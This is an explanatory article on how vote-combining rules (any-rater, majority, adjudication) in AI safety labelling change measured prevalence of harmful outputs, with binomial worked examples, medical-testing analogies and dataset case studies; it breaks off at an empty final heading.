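# Any-rater and majority rules in safety labelling: how the vote threshold changes measured prevalence, and what rater agreement can prove

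## How several raters' votes become one safety label

In safety labelling, people called raters read an AI system's outputs and record whether each one is harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted. Developers use these labels to train models, test safety filters and publish rates, such as the percentage of a chatbot's responses that are unsafe. Raters often disagree, so many projects show each output to several of them and combine their answers into a single label. Changing the rule for combining answers can change the published rate, even if no rater changes an answer.

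Raters usually answer a yes-or-no question. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, includes the guidelines for one such task. Raters decide whether a response is "unsafe or not", where unsafe means that it creates or increases a risk of harm, or makes the harm more severe. One unsafe passage makes the whole response unsafe. Under the guidelines, raters should not mark a response as unsafe merely because it is not clearly safe.

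### Two votes of five

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off an antidepressant without seeing a doctor. The response gives a week-by-week schedule for cutting the dose and ends by suggesting that the user talk to a pharmacist. Five raters are asked whether the response is harmful. Two say yes, because it gives dosing instructions to someone with no medical supervision. Three say no, because the information is general and the response refers the user to a professional.

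An *item* is whatever receives a label. Here it is the dosing response, but in other projects it may be a whole conversation or an action that an AI agent took. An item's *vote share* is the fraction of its raters who marked the label as present, which is 0.4 in this case. A *counting rule* turns the votes into one label. Most counting rules can be written as k-of-n, meaning that the item carries the label if at least k of its n raters marked it. The dosing response is labelled harmful under 1-of-5 but not under 3-of-5.

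The *flag rate* of a collection is the fraction of its items that one rater marks, or the average of that fraction over raters. *Prevalence* is the fraction of items that carry the label under a stated counting rule. The two can differ widely. Suppose five raters each mark 10 out of 100 responses, so the flag rate is 10%. If all five mark the same ten, prevalence is 10% under every k-of-5 rule. If no two raters mark the same response, prevalence is 50% under 1-of-5 and zero under 3-of-5.

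### The rules in use

| Counting rule | What it takes with five raters | The dosing response (two yes votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any rater (1-of-5) | one yes | harmful |
| Two or more (2-of-5) | two yes votes | harmful |
| Majority (3-of-5) | three yes votes | not harmful |
| Supermajority (for example 4-of-5) | four yes votes | not harmful |
| Unanimity (5-of-5) | five yes votes | not harmful |
| Adjudication | a further rater settles split items | depends on that rater |
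| Vote share kept | no cut-off | 0.4 |

How strict a threshold is depends on the number of raters. "Two or more" is the majority rule when an item has three raters, but it is laxer than the majority rule when there are five, since a majority then takes three votes. An even number of raters also makes ties possible. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people judge each sampled response, gave the response the label that more than half of them chose, and recorded 5–5 splits separately as ties.

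The intended use of a data set can determine the voting rule. Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, collected labels from three raters for each of 21,000 tweets. They reasoned that a classifier trained on unanimous labels would call a tweet toxic only when the offence was evident. They thought the any-rater rule was risky for a system that acts against tweets automatically, but useful for one that flags them for a human moderator. They adopted the any-rater rule because they believed a post that makes anyone uncomfortable deserves a flag. This reasoning concerns the harm of missing such a post, and doesn't show that a lone rater read a tweet correctly when the other two disagreed.

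Adjudication replaces the raters' vote on items where they disagree. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, a senior reviewer set the final labels. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people and a language model label each item independently. If the case is disputed, a lead adjudicator and a second language model each propose an answer, and three other raters vote between the proposals without knowing who wrote which. Such a procedure still needs a counting rule to determine which items are disputed. If only disputed items are reviewed again, a harm that every first-round rater missed does not get a second review.

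The last option is to keep the vote share and impose no cut-off. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats raters as voters, calls this share a soft label, in contrast to the more common hard label, which gives each item a single answer. Soft labels preserve the split between raters, but they are coarse when there are few raters. In an example from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), one of three raters finds one text offensive, and 100 of 1,000 raters find another offensive. The vote shares are 0.33 and 0.10, so the first text looks more toxic, but it may not be. Rater numbers can differ this much in practice, as in a widely used collection of online comments from Jigsaw that has anywhere from 3 to 4,936 raters per text.

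### Why three to five raters and a majority

Majority voting is the most common method among projects that report how they combine labels. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed 591 papers that introduced text data sets of all kinds. Of the papers that needed to combine several labels per item into one, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% had a skilled person settle items by hand, and 1% used statistical models that weight raters by their estimated accuracy. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing, so readers of those papers cannot tell what a positive label means.

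The argument for majority rule depends on the question having a right answer and on raters making independent mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, uses the majority vote of three raters as its ground truth. It cites a similar theoretical result, in which label error falls exponentially with the number of raters.

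Real raters gain less from a majority vote than they would if their errors were independent. In *BabelSafe*, single raters matched the benchmark's own label on 72.6% of judgments about responses, and the majority of ten matched it on 82.7% of responses, with ties counted as misses. With independent errors at the same rate, the majority would have matched it on about 89%. The shortfall suggests that raters' departures from the benchmark's label cluster on particular responses, so voting corrects fewer of them. The benchmark's builders deliberately made these responses difficult, close to the line between safe and unsafe.

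The habit of using three to five raters arose more by accident. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could stand in for expert raters. In one task, the workers scored news headlines for emotions such as anger and fear. Averaged over all the scales, the mean of four workers' scores agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten were too few for fear. These results came from averaging numerical scores, which differs from taking a yes/no vote on harm. For yes/no questions, Snow and colleagues used a simple majority with ties broken at random, and noted that under this rule, adding one rater to an odd-sized group doesn't change accuracy.

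Another problem with two raters is that they provide no consensus to compare a language model with. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a test for replacing human raters with a model, recommends at least three people for this reason. Cost limits the number of raters, since each extra one adds a payment for every item. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 English-language data sets of hate speech and other abuse, nine of which had roughly three to five raters per item, or fewer.

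In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the convention to Snow and colleagues and object that it came from general machine-learning work and was not designed for evaluating models. They simulated comparisons between two models, using response patterns from real data sets on topics including toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. Telling the models apart reliably on the smallest possible budget almost always took more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) explain an exception in *Building better AI benchmarks*. If the score is simply how often a model matches the majority vote, money is generally better spent on extra items than on extra raters. Three raters may therefore be a sensible choice for some purposes, but they are too few to show how opinion on a single item divides.

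All of this concerns *reliability*, which is how consistently different raters, or the same raters on another day, would answer. *Validity* is how well the label matches the property it is meant to record, in this case whether the dosing response is harmful. According to Klie and colleagues, reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, five raters who share a false belief about antidepressants can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

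### One standard for all raters, or each rater's own view

Whether the two yes votes are mistakes depends on the raters' task. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* from *descriptive* labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the guidelines define what counts as present, and every rater must apply that definition regardless of their own views. A company that enforces a content policy needs this kind of label. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, as in an opinion survey.

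An experiment on 200 Twitter posts showed the difference between asking raters for their personal view and asking them to apply set criteria. The posts were deliberately contentious, all taken from an older data set in which three raters had split two to one on each. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled every post as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they "personally feel" the post is hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a brief definition.

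| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even on posts chosen because people had disagreed about them, while the brief definition removed none. Asking about "criteria" is evidently not enough to make a task prescriptive, because raters with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. The high kappa in the guided group shows that 20 people could apply the same standard. The experiment did not test whether that standard was a valid one for hate speech.

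Some safety data sets are clearly prescriptive. For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) had three trained raters judge 3,000 model responses to plainly dangerous requests, after several rounds of testing the guidelines on edge cases. The raters were unanimous on 92% of responses, and the majority decided the rest. The requests were extreme by design, which probably made agreement easier. Other data sets are harder to classify. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that two popular collections of labelled chatbot responses, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, supply safe/unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider this middle ground the worst option, because the labels neither apply one standard consistently nor provide an interpretable survey of opinion.

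In a prescriptive task, the guidelines are meant to determine the answer, so a lone yes among five votes is probably an error, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to discard it. But the lone rater may be the only one who read a long response to the end, and under the MLCommons guidelines a single unsafe passage makes the whole response unsafe. The guidelines may also have a gap. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in such tasks as a signal to check both the raters and the guidelines. For the dosing response, that means checking the guidelines on prescription drugs. If they forbid dosing schedules for people without medical supervision, the two yes votes were right and the majority label is wrong.

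In a descriptive task, which has no official answer, the same single yes vote is a minority view. A majority vote discards that view, which is part of what the survey was meant to find. The vote share preserves it, and the any-rater rule suits a project that wants to catch whatever anyone objects to. Five people are still a very small survey. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's beliefs about one item takes dozens of people, if not hundreds.

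The votes alone rarely show which case applies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three raters per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a real disagreement about where to draw the line or one rater misreading the post. Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement: raters misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the policy wording is ambiguous, or people's values differ. A majority vote treats all three the same way, although better training would help with the first, clearer wording would help with the second, and the third calls for deliberation about whose views should count.

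Readers of a published figure such as "4% of responses were harmful" need to know how much it would change under a different rule for combining raters' votes, and whether the agreement score reported with it can show that the labels are correct.

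## How the vote threshold sets the count

Every item has some chance *p* that a rater picked at random from the pool would mark it. For the dosing response, *p* might be 0.4. If *n* raters judge an item without seeing one another's answers, the number who mark it behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, which follows the binomial distribution. The chance that at least *k* of the *n* raters mark the item is

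P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* raters out of *n*. The expected prevalence under a k-of-n rule is the average of this chance over all the items. With five raters, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ under the any-rater rule and 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ under the majority rule.

| Chance that one rater marks the item | Labelled under 1-of-5 | Labelled under 3-of-5 |
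|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

The any-rater rule makes every uncertain item more likely to get the label than a single rater's vote would. The majority rule does this only for items that more than half of the pool would label, and it makes items that fewer than half would label less likely to get it.

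Prevalence therefore depends on how *p* is spread over the items, as well as on its average. Suppose two collections both have a flag rate of 10%. In the first, every item has a 10% chance of a flag from each rater, so the expected prevalence is 41.0% under 1-of-5 and 0.9% under 3-of-5. In the second, a fifth of the items have a 50% chance and the rest have no chance, so the expected prevalence is 19.4% under 1-of-5 and 10.0% under 3-of-5. The results differ because the flag rate fixes only the average of *p*, while the five-rater formulas also depend on the averages of higher powers of *p*, up to p⁵.

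The formula treats raters as interchangeable draws from a pool. If the same five people label everything, one rater who flags often can account for most of the any-rater count. Suppose four of them each flag 5% of items and the fifth flags 30%. Their average flag rate is 10%, but the any-rater count is at least 30% of items. The majority count is at most 10%, because each majority positive needs flags from at least two of the other four raters, and their flags total only 20% of the number of items.

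### A 10% flag rate at three levels of agreement

The beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, is a common model for the spread of *p*. The number of marks per item then follows the beta-binomial distribution. The average of *p* is α / (α + β). The *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of variance in votes that comes from differences between items, is 1 / (1 + α + β). *Migraine day frequency in migraine prevention* uses the same model and formula, with the 28 days of a treatment cycle in place of raters. In this model, the intraclass correlation also equals the correlation between two ratings of the same subject, as *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation* notes.

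If the flag rate is 10% and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, then 1 + α + β = 1 / 0.3 = 3.333, so α + β = 2.333. Since α is a tenth of that sum, α = 0.2333 and β = 2.1.

The any-rater count depends on how often all five raters leave an item unmarked. The first rater leaves an item unmarked 90% of the time. An unmarked item is more likely to have a low *p*, so the next rater is a little more likely to leave it unmarked too. After *j* raters have left an item unmarked, the chance that the next one does the same is (β + j) / (α + β + j). For the five raters, these chances are 0.900, 0.930, 0.946, 0.956 and 0.963. Their product is 0.729, so 27.1% of items get at least one mark.

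The majority count is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five marks. For three marks, the beta-binomial formula gives

10 × [α(α + 1)(α + 2)] × [β(β + 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)(α + β + 2)(α + β + 3)(α + β + 4)]

which is 10 × 0.6427 × 6.51 / 1,138.4, or 3.7%. The same method gives 1.9% for four marks and 0.8% for five, a total of 6.4%.

| Intraclass correlation | 1-of-5 | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 1-of-5 count divided by 3-of-5 count (before rounding) |
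|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 48 |
| 0.3 | 27.1% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 16.1% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0, every item has the same 10% chance of a mark, and chance alone determines which items get the label. As the correlation rises, the marks are concentrated on fewer items, so the any-rater count falls toward the flag rate and the majority count rises toward it. The 2-of-5 count rises and then falls.

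Collections with the same flag rate and intraclass correlation can have different counts. Suppose 27% of items each have a 37% chance of being flagged by each rater, and the rest are never flagged. This collection also has a flag rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, but its any-rater count is 24.3% instead of 27.1%, and its majority count is 7.2% instead of 6.4%. The correlation also describes single votes, not the combined label. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) knew of no coefficient for the reliability of a majority vote on yes/no data.

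### When the question has a true answer

The points so far hold whether or not any response is really harmful. Now suppose that the guidelines determine a correct label for every response, as in a prescriptive task, and that 1% of responses are truly harmful. Each rater marks 60% of the harmful responses (their *sensitivity*) and leaves 98% of the harmless ones unmarked (their *specificity*), so they wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones. Errors are independent between raters.

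Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are harmful, and each of five raters independently misses a harmful response with probability 0.4 and marks a harmless one as harmful with probability 0.02. All five raters miss a harmful response with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the any-rater rule counts about 990 of the 1,000. At least one rater marks a harmless response with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which adds about 9,510 false positives and brings measured prevalence to 10.5%. Under the majority rule, about 683 harmful responses and 8 harmless ones get three or more marks, so measured prevalence is 0.69%.

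| Rule | Harmful responses found | Harmless responses labelled harmful | Resulting prevalence | Share of positives that are truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 2% | 2.6% | 23% |
| 1-of-5 | 99% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 9% |
| 2-of-5 | 91% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 71% |
| 3-of-5 | 68% | 0.008% | 0.69% | 99% |

None of these counts matches the true prevalence of 1%. The any-rater rule finds nearly every harmful response but overstates prevalence tenfold. Under the majority rule, a far larger share of the flagged responses are harmful, but almost a third of the harmful responses are missed. The 2-of-5 count happens to be about as far above 1% as the 3-of-5 count is below it, but different error rates would change both counts.

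Medicine has the same problem when doctors combine several tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes an "OR" rule, also known as "believe the positive", which diagnoses the disease if any test is positive. It also covers screening programmes that require at least *k* positive results out of *n*, whose designers choose *k* and *n* to keep errors within set limits.

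Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, set out the arithmetic. If the tests err independently, the OR rule misses a case only when every test misses it, so the combined sensitivity is one minus the product of the miss rates. A healthy person gets a negative result only if every test is negative, so the combined specificity is the product of the separate specificities. Sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. For any rule, measured prevalence is

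true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity and specificity are those of the combined result. The counts in the table above follow from this equation. Epidemiologists also solve it for true prevalence, a correction that carries over to automated judges.

Requiring every test to be positive lowers measured prevalence. A 2020 survey in Norrbotten, Sweden, counted people as having had COVID-19 only if two antibody tests were both positive, and found a prevalence of 1.9%. After allowing for the tests' error rates, Böttcher and colleagues estimated it at 2.5%, although their interval ran from 1.1% to 5.0%.

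The OR rule works well when each test has very few false positives. For three common COVID-19 antigen tests with specificities of 99.0% or more, Böttcher and colleagues calculated that the rule would raise sensitivity from 75% or less for each test alone to 97.5%, with a false-positive rate of only 1.3%. At a true prevalence of 1%, about 43% of the positives would be real, compared with 9% for the five raters in the example. Even a rater who wrongly marks only 2% of harmless responses has at least twice the false-positive rate of any of these tests.

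### Why rare labels suffer most

Keep the same five raters and change only how common harm is.

| True prevalence | 1-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.5% | 13.7% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 0.69% |
| 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.08% |

When harm is rare, most responses counted under the any-rater rule are harmless, because 9.6% of harmless responses get at least one mistaken mark. The any-rater count can't fall below that rate. If a developer cut harmful responses tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the any-rater count would drop only from 10.5% to 9.7%. The majority count would drop about ninefold, close to the true reduction, though it would understate the level of harm both before and after.

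Real data can show the same pattern. Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2021), in *What is the ground truth?*, studied a collection of sound recordings with five raters per file. They found that moving from the any-rater rule to a majority reduced the most common label from 3,168 files to 2,401 and the rarest from 116 to 8. Factors other than rarity also mattered, since "footsteps", the second most common label, fell by two thirds.

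The majority rule can undercount rare labels if too few raters recognise them. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that a majority vote recovers the true proportion of each class as the number of raters grows, if their errors are independent and enough of them can recognise each class. Roughly, raters' average accuracy on the rare class must be above one half. If some raters are right 80% of the time on rare cases and the others almost never are, the first group must make up more than 62.5% of the pool. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because when 1% of the data is harmful, a rater who never marks anything as harmful is still 99% accurate.

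With realistic numbers of raters, majority voting often misses items in the rarer class. Singer and colleagues tested it on 16 yes/no data sets with reference answers, and it recovered an average of 73% of the rarer class. Their own method, which estimates each rater's skill on each class separately, recovered 86%. The data sets cover general tasks such as judging sentiment or the relevance of web pages, so the percentages may not hold for safety labels.

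Raters can become less sensitive when what they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images on average. The researchers then drew one, three, five or seven judgments per image and took the majority. At 10% prevalence, larger groups had a higher miss rate, while at prevalences between 25% and 75% they made fewer errors.

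This happens because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer. If each rater has sensitivity *s*, a majority of three finds a rare case with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s), which is less than *s* when *s* is below one half. If sensitivity in the harm example were 40% instead of 60%, a majority of five would find 32% of harmful responses and a majority of 21 only 17%.

The students knew how many cancerous cells to expect and were judging pictures, so their miss rate can't be applied to people who read chatbot responses. But those people may also work through long runs of harmless material. In a later field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the practice images, on which workers received feedback, and kept it at 20% in the images awaiting labels. Workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. Sensitivity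 evidently depends on how a project trains its raters and on what else they see, so a figure from a balanced test set may be too high for material that is rarely harmful.

### When raters share errors

The calculations with independent errors assume that raters are equally likely to mislabel any harmless response as harmful. In practice, some harmless responses are much easier to mislabel than others. Several raters may mistake a novelist's poisoning scene for instructions, but none would label a pancake recipe as harmful.

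Suppose that 4% of harmless responses are misleading, that each rater marks half of these, and that nobody marks the other 96%. Each rater still wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses overall. The any-rater count falls from 10.5% to 4.8%, because the false marks are concentrated on fewer responses. The majority count rises from 0.69% to 2.7%, because half of the misleading responses receive three or more marks. About three quarters of the majority's positives are now false. The majority rule now overstates harm instead of understating it, even though no rater has become less accurate.

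If the raters shared every error, their votes would be identical and all the rules would give 2.6%, still more than twice the true rate. In general, shared errors reduce the differences between the rules' counts but don't necessarily make the counts more accurate.

Böttcher and colleagues give limits that hold however the tests depend on one another. Under the OR rule, the combined false-positive rate is at least the highest rate of any single test and at most the sum of all the tests' rates. Similar limits apply to sensitivity. For the five raters, these limits put the any-rater count between 2.6% and 10.9%, so the 10.5% obtained by assuming independent errors is close to the upper limit.

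Fanshawe and colleagues measured this effect in 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test had a specificity of 0.901. If the errors were independent, calling a patient positive after either test would lower this to 0.811, but the observed figure was 0.864 because many of the same healthy people tested positive both times. The second test still added 48 false positives. Sensitivity stayed at 0.900, rather than rising to the 0.990 expected under independence, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. The data included only ten cancers.

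### Adding raters

A further rater can add a mark to an item but can't remove one. The any-rater count of a fixed set of items can therefore only rise or stay the same as raters join. With independent errors, the harm example gives these counts:

| Raters per response | Any rater | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 0.69% |
| 11 | 20.7% | 0.75% |
| 21 | 35.2% | 0.83% |

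The true prevalence is 1% in every row. As raters are added, the majority count first drops because false positives disappear, then climbs slowly towards 1% because each rater finds more than half of the harmful responses. The any-rater count would eventually reach 100%, because each rater has some chance of flagging a harmless response by mistake.

Two any-rater figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of raters per response. Otherwise, a project with 11 raters per response would appear to have found three times as much harm as a project with three, even with the same chatbot and pool of raters. The same problem can arise within one data set. The number of raters per comment varies widely in the Jigsaw collection, so an any-rater rule would partly measure how many people had read each comment. Any rule that requires a fixed number of votes, such as "two or more", has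 this defect to some degree.

### Extra raters only after a split

Many projects save money by assigning more raters only where the first ones disagree. Suppose three raters judge every response and two more join if the three split. What this does to the count depends on the rule:

- **Majority:** nothing changes. Three matching votes already decide a vote of five, so the project gets exactly the 3-of-5 label. In the harm example it needs an average of 3.1 raters per response instead of five.
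- **Any rater:** the two extra raters have no effect. A split response already has a mark, and a response with no marks never reaches them. The rule may look like 1-of-5 but is really 1-of-3, and it gives 6.8% instead of 10.5%.
- **Two or more:** a response with one early mark gets two further chances at a second, while a response with none gets no further chance. The count is 1.23%, slightly below the 1.29% that five raters on every response would give.

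*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) labelled 58,000 Reddit comments using 27 emotion labels and a neutral label. It assigned three raters to each comment, and two more if no two of the three had chosen the same emotion. If two raters chose joy and one chose anger, the comment got no more raters, so anger stayed at one vote. If the three chose joy, anger and fear, two more raters read the comment, and anger had two more chances at a second vote. Keeping every emotion with at least two votes therefore applies a 2-of-3 rule to some comments and a 2-of-5 rule to others.

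A more flexible scheme keeps adding raters until one answer is clearly ahead. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) simulated a stopping rule of this type. The rule used few workers on easy tasks and more on hard ones, and kept errors below 5% with an average of fewer than eight workers per task. It suits projects that need the leading answer for each item. An any-rater count from the same votes would be hard to interpret, because the most contested items would get the most raters and so have the most chances to be flagged.

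Some projects start with two raters and bring in a third person to settle disagreements. If that person is an ordinary rater who votes without seeing the earlier answers, the result is a 2-of-3 majority. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, two raters discuss their disagreements during the early stages of labelling, and a senior researcher decides if they can't agree. The binomial formula doesn't describe such a label, because the votes are no longer independent and the senior researcher's outweighs the others.

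First-round raters can all miss a sizeable share of the harmful responses. With two raters of 60% sensitivity, 16% of harmful responses get two "no" votes and no further review. The same problem occurs in medical research with "discrepancy analysis", which uses a further test to settle only the cases where a new test and an imperfect reference test disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased.

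One partial remedy is to also review some labels on which the raters agree. In *Guarding with Judgment*, 4,964 labels went to adjudication. The two human raters had disagreed on 4,032 of them. They had agreed on the other 932, but a language model's independent assessment differed from theirs. This kind of review can catch some errors that the human raters share, unless the model makes the same ones.

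The number of judgments falls further if a second rater checks only the responses the first one marked. This takes about 1,026 judgments per 1,000 responses in the harm example, compared with 2,000 if both raters read everything. A response is labelled harmful only if both raters say yes, so measured prevalence drops to 0.40%, and the project finds only 36% of the harmful responses.

### Several harm questions at once

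Safety raters often answer several questions about each response, such as whether it encourages self-harm, gives dangerous medical advice or helps with a crime. A project may then call the response unsafe if the answer to any question is yes. Similarly, in an example Böttcher and colleagues mention, a patient has influenza if a test for type A or type B is positive. Either type is influenza by definition, just as any one kind of harm can make a response unsafe. An any-rater rule instead combines several raters' answers to the same question.

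False marks accumulate as raters or questions are added. Suppose each rater answers six questions about every response and wrongly answers yes to each question on 0.5% of harmless responses. If all these errors are independent, one rater wrongly marks 3.0% of harmless responses on at least one question. Five raters give 30 answers per response, and 14.0% of harmless responses get at least one false mark. Splitting a broad question into narrower ones can therefore raise an any-rater count even if the responses stay the same and each narrow question has a low error rate.

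A majority rule can give two different counts of unsafe responses, depending on whether the project applies it to each question separately or first combines each rater's answers across all questions. Suppose one of five raters marks a response for self-harm, another for medical advice and a third for crime, while the other two mark nothing. Under the first method the response is safe, because no question has more than one vote. Under the second it is unsafe, because three of the five raters marked something. The second method never gives a lower count than the first, because a response with three votes on one question also has three raters who marked something. If a report states only that it used "majority vote" on six categories, readers can't tell which of the two counts it gives.

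## How far prevalence moves in real data sets

The most direct way to measure the effect of a threshold is to count the positives in the same set of votes under both 1-of-5 and 3-of-5. A limited search found no published set of AI outputs with five raters per item that gives both counts. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a study of a chatbot's safety layer, five clinicians all rated the same 60 randomly chosen profiles, and three of the five, in varying combinations, rated each of the others. The votes on the 60 shared profiles could supply the comparison. An any-rater count over the whole study would be harder to interpret because it would apply 1-of-5 to some profiles and 1-of-3 to the rest.

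The published figures for AI outputs come from projects that used three raters per item, two raters and an adjudicator, or more than a hundred raters. Comparisons of 1-of-5 and 3-of-5 thresholds are available for sound recordings and for comments people wrote online.

### Three raters per response

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), three people judged each of 1,000 model responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain. All three agreed on 726 responses and disagreed on the other 274.

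| Votes | Responses |
|---|---|
| Two safe, one unsafe | 87 |
| Two unsafe, one safe | 64 |
| One safe, one unsafe, one uncertain | 27 |
| Other splits involving "uncertain" | 96 |

Moving from a 2-of-3 rule to the any-rater rule adds every response with exactly one unsafe vote to the unsafe count. That is at least 87 + 27 = 114 responses, or 11.4% of the collection. Some of the other 96 may also have a single unsafe vote.

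The gap of 114 stays the same however many of the 726 unanimous responses were unsafe, but the ratio between the two counts changes. Leaving aside the 96 other splits, if 50 of the unanimous responses were unsafe, the count would double from 114 under the majority rule to 228 under the any-rater rule. If 400 were unsafe, it would rise by only a quarter, from 464 to 578. When a project reports that "the any-rater rule doubled our rate", the doubling therefore depends partly on its raters and partly on how many blatant cases it collected.

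The "uncertain" option means developers must decide how to count uncertain votes, a choice that doesn't arise in a yes/no task. A response with one unsafe vote and two uncertain votes has no unsafe majority, but it has no safe votes either. A developer who counts it as safe will publish a lower unsafe rate than one who excludes it.

### A hundred raters per conversation

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more votes per item than most projects do. In conversations of up to five turns, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In DICES-350, one part of the data, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters and 36,400 ratings.

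Each rating combined a rater's answers to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy breaches. A rating was unsafe if any answer was "yes", and unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". Of all ratings, 33% were unsafe, 6% were unsure and just over 60% were safe.

The 33% is a flag rate averaged over raters, and it already reflects an any-question rule, under which a rating counts as unsafe if the rater finds a problem on even one question. The rate would be lower if a rating needed two separate problems to count as unsafe.

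With 104 raters, an any-rater count would be close to useless. If only 2% of the pool would flag a conversation, the binomial formula gives an 88% chance that at least one of the 104 flags it. The count would also depend heavily on quality control. If one of the removed raters had marked everything unsafe, keeping that person would have raised any-rater prevalence to 100% but hardly changed the majority count.

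Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd with experts. For each conversation, one trust-and-safety specialist gave a label and a pool of five specialists verified it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations:

- 30% were unsafe according to the expert and safe according to the crowd;
- 4% were unsafe according to the crowd and safe according to the expert.

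Expert prevalence was 26 percentage points above crowd-majority prevalence on the same conversations. The experts write rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so they may have applied a stricter standard or recognised policy breaches that other people would not know about.

A lower threshold for the crowd might have closed the gap, depending on the vote shares behind the 30%. If 40% of the crowd flagged most of those conversations, a slightly lower threshold would recover them. If almost nobody did, the threshold would have to fall so far that it let in many conversations the experts considered safe. The 34% figure doesn't show which case applies, but the released data include every rater's vote, so readers can check.

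All the conversations were adversarial, and the researchers deliberately drew about half of the sample from conversations labelled unsafe and half from those labelled safe, so these percentages don't estimate how often the chatbot was unsafe in ordinary use. This even split also affects the disagreement figures. In a collection where experts considered only 1% of conversations unsafe, the share that only the experts considered unsafe could be at most 1%, however differently the two groups judged.

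DICES could still fill the gap in the published counts. Aroyo and colleagues point out that with so many ratings, researchers can draw smaller samples to model a project of the usual size. A researcher could pick five of the 104 ratings at random for each conversation, count the conversations labelled unsafe under the 1-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules, and repeat the draw many times. This would show the average difference in prevalence between the rules and how much it varies with the choice of raters.

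### Two raters and an adjudicator

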